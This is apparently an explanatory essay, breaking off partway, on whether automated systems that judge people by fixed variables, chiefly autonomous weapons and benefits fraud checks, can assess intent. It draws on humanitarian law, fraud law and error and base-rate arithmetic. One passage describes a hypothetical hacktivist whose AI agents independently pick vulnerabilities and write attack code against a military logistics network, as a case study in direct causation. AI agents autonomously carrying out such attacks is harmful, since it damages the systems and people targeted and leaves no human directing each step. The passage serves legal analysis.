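# Can systems that judge people by a fixed set of variables be trusted with decisions about intent?

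## What does it mean to judge a person by fixed variables?

Governments, armies and companies use automatic systems to sort people, for example into honest and dishonest claimants or harmless and dangerous passers-by. Each system works from a list of variables, which are observable quantities such as temperature, speed or reported income. The designers fix this list before the system is used on anyone. A landmine responds to pressure. A benefits agency's fraud check might compare a claimant's reported income with an employer's records. Security camera software uses shapes and movements in the picture, and a filter that screens requests to an AI model uses the words of the request.

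None of these lists includes the person's intent, which is what they are trying to bring about by acting. No sensor measures it. Critics conclude that a system that relies on these lists cannot tell an attacker from a bystander, or a cheat from someone who made a mistake on a form, and that it will act on misleading appearances.

The objection matters most when the action is lethal, so autonomous weapons are its central case. Once a human activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), lists what the sensors of such weapons measure: heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it includes mines, certain loitering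 munitions (which circle an area until a target appears) and the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Apart from mines, armies today mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The dispute is over using them against people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that the presence of a person would trigger. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

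### From sensor to action

In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, Richard Moyes described one sequence that all sensor-based weapons follow. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a certain time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. No human acts between the first stage and the last. A fraud check follows the same sequence, but it analyses a record instead of sensor data and freezes a payment instead of applying force.

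Suppose a camera monitors the fence of a military base and someone approaches on foot at night. Software turns the camera's image into variables describing a shape about 1.7 metres tall, warmer than the ground and moving towards the fence at 3 metres a second. A classifier then turns these variables into a category such as "threat". Many classifiers first produce a probability, say a 0.8 probability of hostile intent. The system's designers have chosen a threshold, the probability above which it acts. For the same person and the same image, the system would sound an alarm, or fire a gun if it controls one, with a threshold of 0.7 but do nothing with a threshold of 0.9.

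Engineers can write the classifier by hand, for example with a rule that anything taller than a metre that moves quickly towards the fence after dark is a threat. They can also have a computer learn it by collecting thousands of recordings, labelling each one "intruder" or "harmless", and letting an algorithm adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. A learned classifier may pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down, but it still works only from the camera's picture. If the man at the fence is running because the guardhouse has just phoned to tell him to hurry, neither version can take the call into account. Moyes describes this limit as the sensor "language" of a system. A system whose only sensor measures pressure can represent a target only as pressure.

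"Fixed" describes the inputs, and the rule that connects them may or may not be fixed. Moyes allows that a future weapon might build its own target criteria while in operation, but it would still need some structure that leads from sensor data to force. On his account, learning can leave a commander with little hope of predicting the weapon's mistakes, because people may be unable to find out which features trigger a learned classifier, and the objects it wrongly picks out may look nothing like the real targets to a human.

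According to the ICRC, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains answerable for it. This seems right, and if so, the machine doesn't "decide" about the man at the fence. When a person is judged by fixed variables, people have judged a type of person beforehand, in general terms, and a machine later checks whether somebody matches the description.

### Target profiles and the mine

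In weapons, this description is called a target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force without further human assessment. Existing profiles use weight (many landmines), the shape of a heat source (some anti-tank munitions), sound (certain torpedoes) or a radar signature (some missile defences). Moyes contrasts these weapons with rifles, artillery shells and ordinary bombs. A person who fires a shell has judged that the target is at a certain place at a certain time, so the shell needs no description of the target. A weapon with a target profile attacks anything that matches the profile, wherever and whenever it appears.

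An anti-personnel mine has about the simplest profile possible, with pressure as the single variable and a spring as the classifier. International law defines such a mine by its purpose, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". When more than about 10 kilograms bears on the mine, the spring compresses far enough to detonate it. The mechanism involves no probability, because the designer decided in advance that anything that presses hard enough counts as a target, whether it is an enemy infantryman, a farmer, a three-year-old child, a cow or a cart.

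Moyes draws the intended targets and everything that matches the profile as two overlapping circles. The amount of overlap varies widely between weapons. A weapon tuned to the sound of individual enemy ships might hit little else. An anti-vehicle mine that takes more than 150 kilograms to set off will not detonate under a person on foot, but it will under a tractor. A munition that seeks the heat of vehicle engines in general will strike civilian cars as readily as armoured vehicles, and a commander whose suppliers tested it only on armoured vehicles may not know this. An unintended result becomes more likely the longer such a weapon operates and the more varied the things that come near it.

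Moyes calls the profile "only an approximation of intent", meaning the intent of the people behind the weapon, what they want it to hit. The critics' objection concerns the intent of the person in front of the weapon. A weapon can get better at matching the first without getting better at judging the second. A mine that could distinguish enemy soldiers from farmers would match its makers' purpose much better, but it would still detonate under a soldier walking across the field to surrender.

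Both gaps come from using proxies, variables that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. The size of a debt, for example, might stand in for intent to defraud. For weapons aimed at people, the possible proxies are contours, gestures, clothing and objects in the hand. Maya Brehm argued in a November 2019 policy note for Article 36 that detecting a firearm is not enough to identify a valid target, even if the machine also has data on the bearer's attire, gestures, height and location. The ICRC gives a more general reason to doubt that profiles can fit people, citing the "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in war.

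A proxy can produce two kinds of error. In a false positive, the system classifies a harmless person, such as the farmer on the mine, as a threat or a cheat. In a false negative, it classifies a dangerous or dishonest person as harmless. Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the system classifies someone as a threat. Suppose the classifier at the fence gives a night jogger a 0.3 probability of being a threat, an attacker in a repairman's overalls 0.5, a courier in a hurry 0.6 and an attacker with a rifle 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 clears both harmless people but also lets the disguised attacker through. Lowering it to 0.4 stops both attackers, along with the courier. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the courier scores higher than the disguised attacker. Moyes finds the same tension in the design of profiles, where narrow ones tend to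 miss real targets and crude ones tend to hit other things. Better variables might separate the courier from the attacker. Whether even the best rule would still make some errors is a separate question about probability.

### A mother, two children and two toy guns

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier, the organisation argued, could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, and would understand that nobody meant harm. A fully autonomous weapon might detect a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

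The mother's movement, behaviour, intent and motive are easy to confuse. Her movement is her speed and direction across the ground, which a sensor can measure. Her behaviour is the activity that the movement is part of, chasing two children. Her intent is to stop the game, and her motive is fear for their lives. A woman bringing ammunition to two young fighters might run along the same line at the same speed with a completely different intent. A neighbour who chased the children because the noise annoyed her would have the same intent as the mother but a different motive, and the soldier would have no reason to treat her differently, because what matters to him is what she is trying to do.

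If he reaches that judgment, he does so through context, meaning facts about a situation that change what an action means and that a system's variables may not include. The guns are plastic, the children are the woman's, and perhaps they play on that corner every afternoon. A good enough camera might show that the guns are plastic, but its current image would not show what the children did on earlier afternoons. The ICRC gives a similar example involving an object. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians, though its shape, heat and speed may stay the same throughout.

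The first reply came in the comments on the blog Duck of Minerva, where the political scientist Charli Carpenter had welcomed the report on the day of its release. A reader she addressed as Mark wrote that the report was "filled with unsupported assertions about what machines can't do". He picked out its claim that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires a soldier to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, "something a robot could not do". He asked what level of understanding the task needs, what level soldiers typically have, and how anyone knows that a robot could not reach it. He added that, with capable enough software or tight enough limits on use, autonomous weapons might plausibly harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

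Mark opposed these weapons as a threat to humanity and believed that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. But he complained that a case based on machine incompetence would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI. Carpenter answered that campaigners often choose the part of an argument most likely to move their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's organisational culture inclined it towards protecting civilians. This explains the choice of argument but does not supply the missing evidence. The toy-gun story shows how a sensor reading could mislead, but not how often one would, or how often a nervous nineteen-year-old with a rifle would make the same mistake. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which produced the 2012 report with Human Rights Watch, has restated the claim that such weapons would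 be unable to interpret complex situations. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the concern to policing.

### The argument in five premises

Mark's questions are hard to answer while the objection remains a single intuition about a single scene. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. How the person ought to be treated depends on what the person intends.
2. The system has nothing to go on except its variables.
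3. Those variables do not settle intent, because people with different intents can produce the same values.
4. A person with access to the context would judge intent better.
5. The errors that result from using the system are unacceptable.

The conclusion is that nobody should let such a system make such a decision. "Better" in the fourth premise refers to contextual judgement, which is working out what an action means from whatever facts turn out to matter, without listing them beforehand.

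People often raise a different objection alongside this one. Brehm distinguishes the danger of targeting the wrong people from the moral problem of targeting anyone by algorithm, which in her view treats people as objects and denies their dignity. The second objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The five premises concern mistakes, so evidence can count for or against them, and the following sections test each one.

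If the first three premises are true, the system will sometimes misjudge people. They do not show that anyone else would do better, which is why Mark's question about soldiers bears on the fourth. Someone who rejects only the fourth premise can accept that the machine will kill harmless people and still prefer it to a soldier who would kill more of them. The fifth is a value judgement, and it may differ between a frozen payment, which an agency can release the next day, and a burst of gunfire.

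## Which decisions turn on intent?

The objection's first premise is that the right way to treat a person depends on what the person intends. Under the law, this is true of some decisions but not others. Intent hardly matters when the target is an incoming missile. When a soldier surrenders, his intent counts to the extent that he shows it. When a civilian seems to be helping one side in a war, lawyers judge the purpose of the act by what can be observed. In a fraud case, a court has to decide what the accused person knew and meant. A machine that cannot detect intent therefore lacks something essential for judging fraud, but almost nothing it needs for dealing with a missile.

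### Missiles, bridges and soldiers

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives, which Article 52 defines by two conditions. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Enemy missiles, tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars generally meet the first condition by their nature. A ship's crew doesn't need to know why anyone launched the missile heading for them, because it would sink the ship even if it had strayed from a test range.

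Whether other objects count as military objectives depends on the situation. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a hotel where troops are staying temporarily, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The hill would count because of its location and the hotel because of its use. The bridge would count because of its purpose, which in Article 52 means intended future use, so an attacker has to judge what the enemy commander intends to do with it, not what anyone standing on it intends.

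Soldiers are more like the missile than the bridge. Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel, are generally lawful targets until they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight. The enemy may attack a soldier asleep in his barracks, even though he intends nothing. So the first premise, as a statement of law, is false for the most ordinary human target in war. A critic may think the law is too harsh here, but a critic who relies on the law can't object that a machine would ignore the sleeping soldier's intent, because a human attacker may ignore it too.

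### Surrender

A soldier stops being a lawful target once he is hors de combat, or out of the fight. Under Article 41, this covers people in the enemy's power, people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, and anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. An attacker must spare anyone he recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat.

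A soldier who is still conscious must express an intention to surrender to be protected. One who drops his rifle and raises his hands is protected even if he would rather fight on, but one who has privately decided to give up and keeps firing is not. An unconscious man is protected without any intention to surrender. Because the evidence is outward, a sensor might seem well suited to detecting surrender.

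Soldiers have no single agreed way of expressing an intention to surrender. The ICRC reports that Belgium, Cameroon and France are among the states that take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean only a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A wounded man might lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy for medical help. In each case the sensor may record the behaviour accurately without showing what it means. A soldier may also feign surrender to deceive the enemy.

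Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two specialists in the law of war, replied in *Out of the Loop*, their defence of autonomous weapons, that human-operated weapons often attack without anyone reading the target's intentions. Crews routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, and nobody seriously claims that their weapons are unlawful as such. The comparison is fair for military aircraft, which are military objectives by nature. It is much weaker for a man on foot thirty metres away, because a human could see his gestures and would have to heed them.

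### Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities

Civilians are the harder case, because the law protects them to begin with and removes the protection for what they do. Under Article 51 they are safe from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty doesn't explain what a direct part is. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that followed several years of expert meetings and came out in 2009, proposes three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

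1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
2. Direct causation: the act would bring about this harm in one causal step, or it forms an integral part of a concrete and coordinated military operation that would.
3. Belligerent nexus: the specific purpose of the act is to cause this harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

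Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping his high command's telephones passes the threshold of harm, but refusing to act as an informer does not, whatever the reason. The test of direct causation distinguishes the person who plants and detonates a roadside bomb from the person who assembled it in a workshop. Similarly, a civilian who drives a truckload of shells to guns firing at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives the same shells from a factory to a port is not, although the truck remains a lawful target. A sensor that recognised the truck, the load and the civilian driver could not distinguish these two cases without information about where he was going and what would happen to the shells when he arrived.

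The ICRC distinguishes belligerent nexus, the required link between an act and the conflict, from intent, though the two look similar. The test concerns the objective purpose of the act, which shows in its design, not the state of mind of each person involved. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities may therefore lose protection even if insurgents forced them to or they are children below the lawful age of recruitment. A person's mental state matters only in extreme cases, such as when a driver doesn't know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. He keeps his protection because he can't meaningfully be said to be performing the hostile act.

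The experts had a practical reason for this. They agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's subjective motives during military operations, so motives cannot guide "split second" decisions about targets. Those decisions must instead rest on verifiable facts about whether the conduct, in the circumstances of that time and place, can reasonably be perceived as an attempt to support one side by directly harming the other.

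This weakens the simple form of the objection, that a machine cannot see into a person's mind, because the law doesn't expect a soldier to do so either. The soldier has to judge the purpose of the act as a reasonable observer would see it.

A judgement can be objective and still depend on facts outside a fixed list of variables. Suppose a crowd blocks a road and holds up an army column. If the people are refugees fleeing the fighting, their conduct lacks a belligerent nexus. If they are standing there to cover an insurgent retreat, it may have one. A camera could record the same number of people on the same stretch of road in both cases. The cases differ in where the people came from, who asked them to come and what the insurgents were doing a few kilometres away. These facts can be verified, but the picture need not show them. The ICRC's guidance also gives the example of an unarmed civilian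 in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but he could look the same on camera as a diner phoning home.

For some acts, however, the objective test comes close to a search for intent. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals for personal gain but loses it during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy. The two thefts could look identical, and there may be no outward evidence to distinguish them until the weapons turn up for sale or in an insurgent camp. A camera would not help, but a sentry who caught the thief in the act would hardly be better placed to judge.

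The words "for such time" mean that a civilian can lose protection and later regain it, which the guidance calls a revolving door. A farmer who goes out one night to plant a bomb loses his protection during that operation and regains it once he has put his equipment away and returned to his fields. Members of organised armed groups whose continuous function is to fight do not regain protection between operations, since otherwise they could be farmers by day and fighters by night, with an advantage over regular soldiers. Two men hoeing the same field may therefore have a different legal status because one of them has a continuous fighting role in an armed group.

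The guidance is an interpretation, and some military lawyers reject parts of it. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) complained that it weighs humanitarian concerns too heavily against military necessity and counts too few activities as direct participation. Looser criteria would expose more civilians to attack, but someone would still have to interpret what those civilians were doing.

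### "Hostile intent" in rules of engagement

Soldiers' rules of engagement, a state's instructions to its forces on when they may use force, include the phrase "hostile intent", which makes the first premise sound like part of their orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which covered US operations worldwide, says that a unit may always defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and defines hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. Troops don't have to wait for either once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile.

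So "hostile intent" refers to a threat that somebody displays, which may differ from what he privately wants. It also has no fixed relation to the law on direct participation in hostilities. The experts behind the ICRC's 2009 guidance generally thought it unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous to define participation by hostile intent. Rules of engagement can forbid force that the law would allow, for political or operational reasons. They can also allow self-defence against violent people who are taking no direct part in hostilities, such as armed robbers. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers, says that lawyers and the people who run operations should "speak the same language" so that forces get effective rules.

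Soldiers' judgements of hostile intent can be crude in practice. In a study of self-defence and hostile intent in recent conflicts, Gaston (2017) reports that international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians for coming too close to checkpoints or convoys, for running away when troops approached, and for tending irrigation ditches and crops. The soldiers assumed that these actions signalled an imminent threat. They used observable variables, such as running and distance from a convoy, as proxies for intent, so putting a person in charge of the decision doesn't guarantee contextual judgement.

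### Fraud and honest mistakes

The law of fraud requires a finding about a person's state of mind. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits fraud by false representation only if they make the representation dishonestly, know that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. To decide whether the person was dishonest, a court first establishes what they actually knew or believed, then asks whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest.

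Two benefit claimants might each report £200 a month less than they earn. One wrote down her take-home pay where the form asked for pay before tax. The other left out some weekend work and hoped nobody would notice. A comparison with tax records may give the agency the same figure for both. A false figure isn't fraud if the claimant honestly believed it, so asking how a reasonable observer would perceive the act can't settle the matter here, although it can with the civilians on the road. Someone has to look at the payslips and the earlier letters, and probably talk to the claimant.

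The agency's other decisions about the same two people may not depend on intent. British social security legislation has long allowed the government to recover certain overpayments that result from a misrepresentation, made "whether fraudulently or otherwise", so both claimants may have to repay the money. The £200 is direct evidence of that debt. It becomes a proxy only when an official treats it as evidence of dishonesty, which has led to wrongful findings of fraud.

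### What the law requires when the attacker is unsure

Soldiers rarely have time to check payslips or conduct interviews, so the law includes a rule for uncertainty. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The ICRC also applies the presumption to conduct, so a civilian keeps his protection when it is unclear whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The sentry therefore may not treat the weapons thief in the window as a participant in the war merely because he might be one, although he may still use force under the stricter standards of law enforcement and self-defence. In a classifier's terms, the rule accepts more false negatives to avoid false positives.

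No treaty specifies how much doubt is too much. In its guidance, the ICRC rejects the standard of a criminal trial and calls for the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would do. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue that some doubt is always present, and that the presumption applies when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hesitate. They add that the law does not require perfection from humans or machines.

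Schmitt and Thurnher also sketch how a weapon could comply. Its software would attach values to sensor data. A small body, which suggests a child, would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, and gunfire from the target would raise it. A human would set the threshold for attack, stricter in a quiet area than on an active battlefield, and a commander would then decide whether the weapon was fit for where it would be used. That decision has to be reasonable, and it becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs on old settings. Schmitt and Thurnher also see an advantage over people. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until someone shoots at it. It would then respond to a hostile act and have much less need to predict one.

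Schmitt and Thurnher propose a rule of thumb: imagine a reasonable human attacker who has all the information available to the weapon, and ask whether that person would attack. Critics complain that this information is too thin. But a reasonable person who knew only that two warm shapes were moving quickly towards him, one of them holding something long, would often want to find out more before shooting. If so, a weapon that followed the rule would hold its fire much of the time when it was near civilians.

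In its position paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, the ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, because they don't choose each target themselves. The assessment has to cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon operates, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is possible only if the legal status of the possible targets is likely to stay the same until the strike. An enemy submarine will still be an enemy submarine in six hours, but a bus carrying soldiers now may be carrying civilians by then.

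An attacker who classifies an object by its purpose must determine what the enemy intends. The ICRC describes the cues for this as "nuanced, context-dependent and non-exhaustive" and concludes that they don't suit generalized target profiles, which have to be standard. It says much the same of the signs that a person is protected from attack. Because that protection can also begin within seconds, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations.

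The two positions are closer than they sound, because in both a human makes the legal judgement before the weapon acts. They differ over how much that human can reasonably foresee. Schmitt and Thurnher's position seems stronger for a weapon that guards an area without civilians for ten minutes, and the ICRC's for one that searches a town all day. The ICRC's claim that no list of cues could be complete is about human behaviour as much as law, and its position paper supports the claim with examples more than proof.

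In *Beyond the Ban*, a later reply to the ICRC and other critics, Trabucco and Heller treat the disagreement as empirical. They argue that the legal case for a ban assumes both that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law and that human soldiers reliably do. Neither assumption is self-evident, in their view, and only a systematic comparison could settle the matter. To show what that comparison would involve, they imagine women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. An attacker would have to recognise that the women are wearing ordinary civilian clothes with no distinctive sign of an armed group, that they are cutting grass rather than digging in, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles.

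This breaks a vague demand for understanding into tasks that someone could test. But all four concern what the women look like and what they are doing, so an observer who sees the scene correctly has the answer. In contrast, an observer could have a perfect view of the person phoning from the restaurant and still not know whether he was guiding an air attack.

### A hostile act that the law may not recognise

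The mother chasing her children was harmless but looked like a threat. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes the opposite case, a hostile civilian whom the legal criteria still class as harmless. He is a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. He sets up a group of AI agents, tells them to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents choose which weaknesses to exploit, write the attack code, decide when to use it and adapt to the network's defences.

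Saito and colleagues assume that his conduct passes the threshold of harm and has a belligerent nexus. Nobody in this example doubts which side he is on. But his act does not meet the requirement of direct causation. The harm does not follow from it in one causal step, because the agents make a series of decisions in between. Nor is the act an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation in the sense of the 2009 guidance. The guidance gives the example of a drone strike, in which several people have set roles in a planned attack on a particular target. Here he is the only person involved, and the operation has no content until the agents work it out. By default he is classed with weapons scientists and munitions workers, who build up a side's capacity to fight without taking a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues conclude that the existing measures cannot distinguish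 his act from theirs "on any observable axis", since both are human acts that lead to harm only through later processes.

The guidance treats the harm from a mine as direct, even though the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it. Saito and colleagues distinguish the hacktivist's case because the person laying the mine sets the rule for when it goes off, whereas the hacktivist leaves the choice of methods and particular machines to the agents. Other lawyers may well reject this distinction, since the hacktivist chose the victim and launched the attack. The case is still hypothetical, as nobody has documented civilian hackers using such a system in the war in Ukraine, though the technical barrier is low.

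If the analysis is right, this case is an exception to the first premise, because everyone knows the man's intent and the law still does not treat it as decisive. Knowing his mind better would not help, because there is no measure of how much of the attack he specified himself. Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale for this, ranging from a user who names the target, the method and each step to one who states only an objective. Companies that host AI agents could record the level whenever a customer starts a task, but a hacktivist who runs the software on his own computer would leave no such record.

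## How much can observable variables reveal about intent?

Everyone knew what the hacktivist wanted, but nobody knows what a person at a fence or checkpoint wants, so a system whose decision should depend on intent has to estimate it from its variables. The objection's third premise is that those variables don't determine a person's intent. Philosophers have invented cases where this is true by construction. For real people, whether it's true depends on which variables the system has and which intents it has to tell apart.

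### One movement, several intents

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man pumping drinking water into a house's cistern from a source that someone has poisoned. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people in the house, and all four descriptions fit the same movement. If he knows about the poison and wants the people dead, he is poisoning them intentionally. If he doesn't know about it, he intends only to fill the cistern, though his arm moves in the same way. Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but wants only his pay.

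The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined boys who each quickly close one eye. One has a twitch, one is winking at an accomplice, and another is parodying the wink to amuse his friends. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the example famous in 1973, when he pointed out that a camera could not tell the twitch from the wink. The movement counts as a wink because of a code the boys share.

In both examples, the philosopher stipulates that the movements are identical. A real wink may well be slower than a twitch, and a man who knows he is killing a family might pump unsteadily. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) complained in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* that many researchers had assumed, without testing it, that most movements fit many intents. They tested this with bottles of water, and their results favour the machine more than the philosophers' examples suggest. To interpret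 such results, it helps to know how well any system could do.

### The least possible error

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls people "observationally identical" if they share the same value on every variable that a system uses. Suppose 100 people at a fence are observationally identical and 20 of them are hostile. The system receives the same input for each of them, so it has no basis for treating them differently. It makes 20 errors if it classifies them all as harmless and 80 if it classifies them all as hostile. Flagging some of them at random produces more than 20 errors on average, because each person flagged is four times as likely to be harmless as hostile. No rule using only these variables can therefore be expected to make fewer than 20 errors.

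Let P be the probability that a person is hostile, given their values for the variables. Among people with the same values, classifying everyone as harmless gives an error rate of P, and classifying everyone as hostile gives an error rate of 1 − P. The best rule chooses the classification with the lower error rate, so its error rate for that group is min(P, 1 − P). The lowest possible error rate for a population is the average of min(P, 1 − P) over everyone in it.

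Suppose 1,000 people approach the fence in a month, and the variables sort them into three groups. In the group of 600, 1% are hostile, so the best rule clears everyone and makes 6 errors. In the group of 300, 20% are hostile, so the best rule still clears everyone and makes 60 errors. In the group of 100, 90% are hostile, so the best rule flags everyone and makes 10 errors. The total is 76 errors, or 7.6%. This is the irreducible error for these variables and these people, and most of it comes from the group of 300.

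Better software cannot distinguish between two people whose inputs are identical. It can calculate speed from a series of positions or run a picture through a neural network, but it will still produce the same output for both people. Processing can also remove differences that the camera recorded. If the software reduces a detailed picture to "tall and fast", it can no longer distinguish between people who fit that description.

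What better software can reduce is the error that comes from not knowing P. Lundberg and colleagues call this learning error. They measure error by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome, which lets them split it into two parts:

expected squared error = variance within groups of identical people + squared distance between the prediction and the group's true average

In the group that is one-fifth hostile, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A system that wrongly estimated P at 0.5 would add a learning error of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. With enough training examples, it could eliminate the learning error, but the variance would remain.

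To reduce the irreducible error, the designers need a new variable that separates hostile people from harmless ones well enough to change how the system classifies some of them. Suppose a better camera shows who among the 100 is carrying something long. If 25 people are, and 18 of those are hostile, then only 2 of the remaining 75 are hostile. The best rule now flags the 25 and makes 9 errors instead of 20. Suppose instead that the new variable divides the 100 into two halves, with 15 hostile people in one and 5 in the other. People in the first half are three times as likely to be hostile, but most people in both halves are harmless, so the best rule still classifies everyone as harmless and makes 20 errors.

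The same applies to people. A sentry who sees, hears and remembers exactly the same things about two strangers has no better basis than a machine for treating them differently. If he does better than the camera, he either has information it lacks or makes better use of the information they share. The mathematics therefore supports the third premise only for a particular list of variables and doesn't show that every list must fail.

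### How sure is sure enough?

So far, every error has counted the same. But shooting a courier and letting an attacker through are different harms, and the threshold for acting should reflect how bad each one is.

If the system acts against a person, the expected harm is the probability that the person is harmless multiplied by the cost of a false positive, or (1 − P) × (cost of a false positive). If it does nothing, the expected harm is P × (cost of a false negative). Acting is better when the expected harm of doing nothing is greater, and rearranging that inequality gives the threshold:

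act if P > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If killing a harmless person is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, it is 0.9. A benefits agency might decide that missing a fraud is four times as bad as sending an honest claimant a needless letter, which gives a threshold of 0.2. At that threshold, the previously useless variable helps, because the agency would write to the half in which 30% are dishonest and not to the half in which 10% are.

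Weighing the harm of each kind of error requires moral and political judgements that the formula doesn't supply. People who disagree about them will set different thresholds for the same classifier. Someone who believes that no number of missed attackers could outweigh one dead child is in effect setting the threshold at 1, so the gun never fires. The legal presumption of civilian status also favours a higher threshold.

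The formula assumes that its input is a real probability, but many classifiers produce scores that only look like probabilities. If a system gives a score of 0.8 to people of whom 30% are hostile, comparing the score with a threshold of 0.7 will get people killed even though their actual probability of being hostile is well below the threshold. The formula also assumes that there are only two options, while a guard may have others, such as shouting a warning and waiting for a response.

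### Ten attackers among ten thousand

P also depends on the base rate, the share of the people examined who have the intent in question. Suppose 10,000 people pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them are attackers. The classifier detects 95% of attackers and raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else. The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
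| Harmless people | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Everyone | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

Of the 509 people flagged, 9.5 are attackers, or under 2%. An advertisement could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, though a rule that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate.

The flag raises the probability that someone is an attacker from 0.1% to about 1.9%. That might justify a guard asking a question or looking in a bag, but it is far below a threshold of 90%. To reach that threshold with the same detection rate, the classifier could raise false alarms for no more than about one in 9,500 harmless people.

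If half of the people approaching a position were attackers, the same classifier would be correct for 95% of the people it flagged. Designers therefore need to know the base rate where the system will operate, but they may have little data on rare events such as attacks. They can also build in the wrong base rate by accident. If they train a classifier on equal numbers of recordings of intruders and harmless visitors, its probabilities will fit a place where half the visitors are intruders.

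### Reasoning backwards from an action to a goal

People usually judge strangers by asking what they could be trying to achieve, rather than by sorting them by height and speed, and a computer can do something similar. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, turns round and runs. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The paper proposes that an observer has a model of how people plan and runs it in reverse to infer their goals from their actions.

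The forward model describes what someone with a given goal would probably do. In their experiments, a figure moves through a simple maze. It can stand still or step in any of eight directions, and each move has a cost until it reaches its goal, with diagonal steps costing more because they are longer. A rational figure takes the cheapest route. The model allows for some mistakes by making cheaper moves more probable instead of certain. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

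P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any movement. Suppose a man on the path to the gate of the military base leaves the path near a gap in the fence. Suppose also that 60% of people heading for the gap leave the path there, and that 10% of people heading for the gate do so to avoid a puddle. The same movement then implies a probability of about 11% that the man is heading for the gap if 2% of all visitors are, and about 86% if half of them are.

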